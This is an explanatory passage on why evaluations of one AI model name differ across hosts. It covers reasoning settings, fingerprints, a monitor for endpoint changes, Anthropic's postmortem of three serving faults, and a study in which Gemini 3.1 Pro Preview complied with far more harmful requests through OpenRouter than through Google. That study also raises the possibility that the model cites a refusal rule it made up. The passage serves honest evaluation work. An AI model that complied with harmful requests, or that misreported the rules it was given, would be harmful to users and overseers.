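Truncation can affect inputs as well as answers. Li and colleagues found that the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, differs between hosts of the same open-weight model. A long document might fit on one route and fail on another.

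Reasoning settings can vary just as much. Of 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints in the *Forty Questions* audit, 11 reasoned on at least 99% of calls, three never reasoned and one reasoned on 38%. One provider's Kimi K2.5 endpoint did not reason and gave answers typical of an older model, Kimi K2, while the other providers' endpoints always reasoned. When the researcher turned reasoning off at those other providers, the usable answers, from three of them, also resembled Kimi K2's. Disabled reasoning could therefore explain the first endpoint's answers, but the provider might instead have served Kimi K2 under the newer name.

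A changed system fingerprint is poor evidence for the date check. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, using one prompt, one account and fixed settings. Even the steadiest, a dated GPT-4o snapshot, returned 37 different values, and `gpt-4.1` returned 223.

A large collection of fingerprints can still help identify which snapshot an alias points to. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 fingerprint values with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's values, and none with the two other dated GPT-4o snapshots. This matched OpenAI's documentation. The method may not last, because OpenAI marks the fingerprint field as deprecated and omits it from its newer Responses API.

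### Causes that look the same from outside

A black-box test, in which the evaluator can only send requests and read responses, can separate causes that the evaluator controls. These include the grader, the request, the output limit and any settings, filters, handles or regions that the provider lets customers choose. Repeating the test can also show when a route changed. But hidden instructions, different weights, lower numerical precision and a new inference engine can all affect the answers in similar ways, and the evaluator usually can't vary any of them individually.

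*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* describes a monitor that regularly sends an endpoint the same prompts and compares the distributions of its answers. In controlled tests, it detected changes in model family, model version, inference engine, precision and temperature. Every change triggered an alarm at the next measurement except lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 measurements to detect.

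The alarm does not show what kind of change occurred, though. When the monitor flagged an endpoint at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company explained that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. An outsider could have worked out when the change happened but would have had to guess the cause.

Exact matches between outputs can also mislead. In *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a developer reports that Google's cloud platform returned only the alias `gemini-flash-latest`, not the model version it pointed to. At temperature 0, the alias's outputs matched those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on five of seven prompts and those of Gemini 3 Flash Preview on four. The developer concluded that the alias pointed to neither model. But the post doesn't include how often each model matches its own output when a prompt is repeated, so seven prompts can't support that conclusion.

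Sometimes several kinds of evidence agree. The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint gave one-word answers typical of Google's Gemma 4 and identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and its token counts on three test messages exactly matched Gemma 4's. *Forty Questions* concludes that the endpoint was serving Gemma 4. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release of Maverick, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its records and reproduced the counts. By 20 October 2026, five days later, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

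The same audit could not find the cause of a difference at Mistral's own API. The endpoint named Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closest to those of a newer Mistral release in two of three runs. Both releases use the same tokeniser and chat template, so the audit could not tell them apart by token counts. Mistral might have been serving the newer release, or the older one with a fixed 12-token addition to the prompt.

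### The Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview case

In June 2026, *the name is not the model*, a single-author study posted to the discussion site LessWrong, sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and through Google's own API. It sent both copies of each request at the same time, with identical prompts, a temperature of 1.0 and the same output limit. Eleven language models then graded the answers. By their median rating, Gemini complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

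The study's automatic parser gave a larger ratio. It looked for a tag that marked a response as accepting the request. Every OpenRouter response contained a tag, but 84 of the 100 Google responses did not. The parser counted none of those 84 as acceptances, even when the model had complied in ordinary prose.

| Grading method | OpenRouter | Google | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tag | 57 of 100 | 6 of 99 | 51 points | 9.4 |
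| Median of eleven graders | 57% | 12% | 45 points | 4.8 |

The parser added only six points to the gap but nearly doubled the ratio, because a ratio is very sensitive to a small denominator. Reporting the share of untagged answers on each route would have exposed the problem immediately. The author also checked 32 answers by hand and agreed with the graders on all of them. This is reassuring, but 32 answers are too few to rule out a small error on one route.

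Several other checks narrowed the cause:

- **Same-route control.** Sending both halves of each pair to OpenRouter gave 16 acceptances in each half, among the 83 requests with two usable answers. The script was therefore not creating the gap by itself.
- **Filters.** Turning off Google's optional content filters left acceptance at 3 of 100, compared with 4 of 80 at the default settings. Those filters can't explain Google's low rate.
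- **Type of request.** For the 14 most dangerous requests, the tag showed two acceptances through OpenRouter and one through Google. Among the other 85, it showed 55 and 5. The gap therefore covered many subjects but was nearly absent for the most dangerous requests.

The author could check the bytes sent to OpenRouter, but not the request that OpenRouter then sent to Google. In another experiment, changing one label in the instructions lowered acceptance from 24% to 4% on the same route handle, so a small difference in the forwarded request could have had a large effect.

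#### What pinning the handles showed

On 23 June, the author restricted OpenRouter to each of two Google provider handles in turn. The handle labelled Vertex accepted 27 of 100 requests, and the one labelled AI Studio accepted 2 of 99. Of the 99 shared requests, 25 were accepted only by Vertex and none only by AI Studio. Both handles returned the same identifier, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219`, so the identifier alone would not have distinguished them.

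The author then sent 20 of the requests five times to each handle. Average acceptance was 23% on Vertex and 2% on AI Studio, so the gap was not due to random sampling. The author also claims that these repeats rule out lower numerical precision as the cause, but they don't, because a lower-precision copy of a model can be consistently more likely to accept or to refuse. Still, it would be surprising if lower precision caused a difference of more than 20 points.

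Through Google's API, 73% of refusals cited a strict refusal rule that was not in the author's prompt, compared with 11% through the AI Studio handle and none through Vertex. Hidden instructions could explain this difference, but the model could also have learned to invent such a rule. When the author asked the model to repeat its instructions, it reproduced a planted test phrase but not the rule.

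#### One identifier over twelve days

The author also repeated the 100 requests through OpenRouter and measured acceptance with the answer tag. Each run returned the same dated identifier.

| Date in June 2026 | Acceptance |
|---|---|
| 11 | 57% |
| 14 | 57% |
| 19 | 35% and 39%, in two runs |
| 23 | 19% |

The scores on 11 and 14 June were equal even though the decision changed on 36 of the 100 requests, so individual decisions are very noisy. But random variation is very unlikely to explain a fall from 57% to 19%.

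A change in routing could explain part of it. If OpenRouter was choosing between the two handles on 23 June, a mixture of their 27% and 2% rates could produce 19%. But no mixture of those rates could produce 57%, so either at least one handle had changed since 11 June, or OpenRouter had earlier used a deployment that the author did not test.

It is also unclear what the date in the identifier guarantees. Google's own API returned a "not found" error when the author requested the dated name. The date may be OpenRouter's label rather than the name of a snapshot that Google promised to keep fixed. Either way, an evaluator who relied on the date would have had no warning of the change.

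#### Limits and replies

This is strong evidence of a difference on one model name, but little evidence of how common such differences are. The study had one author and used one router and 100 requests, most with a single sample per run. The author tested the two handles twelve days after the main comparison, when acceptance had already fallen. OpenRouter supplied the labels "Vertex" and "AI Studio", and the author could not confirm that they matched those Google services.

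The author published the logs and a script that recalculates the results, so others can check the analysis without calling the model. Neither Google nor OpenRouter appears to have replied publicly. A copy of the post from 30 June has no reader comments and opens with wording that LessWrong uses when it rejects text written or edited with a language model, so the site probably rejected the post. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, moderators reject some first posts but keep them visible so that readers can look for mistakes. A rejection on these grounds is not a finding against the data.

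### Anthropic's three serving faults

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, attributes a series of complaints about Claude to three overlapping faults, none of them in the weights. Anthropic's engineers could trace the complaints inside the serving system, which outside evaluators could not do.

| Fault | Began in August | Models | First-party service | Cloud partners |
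|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5th | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Peak of 0.18% on Bedrock, under 0.0004% on Google Cloud |
| Corrupted output | 25th | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Affected, share not published | Not affected |
| Wrong choice of likely tokens | 25th or 26th | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Affected, share not published | Not affected |

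The first fault sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the fault much worse, and the worst hour came two days later.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer to an English question might include a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

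The third fault involved a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. To save time, the sampling software used an approximate search for the most probable tokens. With some batch sizes, the compiled search returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran nearby and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

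The developer's own API, which evaluators often treat as the reference, had the most faults of any route in this case. Someone who compared it with Bedrock in late August 2025 could have found a real difference and wrongly blamed Amazon.

#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It says these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a response with a stray Thai word in the middle can still get full marks on a benchmark that checks only the final answer, as long as that answer is correct.

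Averages also hide faults that affect few requests. Suppose a model normally answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, but gets one in ten of those 900 wrong when they go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the model loses fewer than one correct answer on average. Even at 16%, it loses about 14, or 1.4 percentage points. The real rate was that high for only an hour.

The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change.

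Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and planned to run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

#### Sticky routing

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a server had answered a request, later requests in the exchange were likely to go to the same server. A few people could therefore have a very bad experience even when the overall error rate was low.

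Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers and each user sends 50. If the router chooses a server independently for each request, about a third of users get a wrong server at least once, but usually only once. If the router keeps each user on the first server it chooses, 0.8% of users get a wrong server for all 50 requests and the rest never do. In the real system, which was between these extremes, about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, and some were affected much more severely than others.

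Sticky routing can also mislead an evaluator. Suppose a model scores 90% on normal servers and 80% on the wrong ones, which receive 16% of traffic. With independent routing, a long evaluation would score about 88.4%. With completely sticky routing, the evaluation would have an 84% chance of scoring 90% and a 16% chance of scoring 80%. Repeating the questions in the same session would give the same misleading result. The postmortem doesn't specify whether the router tracked conversations, connections or accounts, so it is safer to spread repeats across new sessions and, where the provider's terms allow it, more than one account.

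### What the logs could and could not have shown

A good log would have narrowed the search in each case, but the provider would still have had to supply the final explanation.

| Case | Useful log fields | Facts only the companies could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini routes | Full answer text, grading outcome, provider chosen by the router, returned identifier, UTC time | The request OpenRouter forwarded, Google's hidden instructions and weights, any updates between the runs |
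| Wrong Claude servers | Conversation, order of calls, input length, request ID, UTC time | Which servers answered, and the load-balancing change |
| Corrupted Claude output | Full answer text, token IDs if available, UTC time | The wrong setting and the servers that had it |
| Wrong choice of tokens | Repeated answers to identical requests, log-probabilities if available, request ID, UTC time | Batch size, numerical precision and the compiler error |

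An evaluator could have found the corrupted output by searching saved English answers for Thai or Chinese characters, even if the benchmark score hadn't changed. The UTC times would have shown when the problem started.

When requests were sent to the wrong servers, grouping results by conversation might have revealed a few sessions with mostly poor answers. An outsider could then have rerun the same requests on Bedrock and in new sessions on the Claude API. Better results in both would have suggested a serving problem on the first-party route, but would not have identified the context-window servers as the cause.

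The compiler error would have been the hardest to find. With log-probabilities, an evaluator could have seen the software skipping the most likely token at temperature 0, but Anthropic's API did not offer them as of March 2025. The evaluator could still have sent Anthropic the request IDs of suspicious answers, and its engineers might have traced each answer to the server and software version that produced it.
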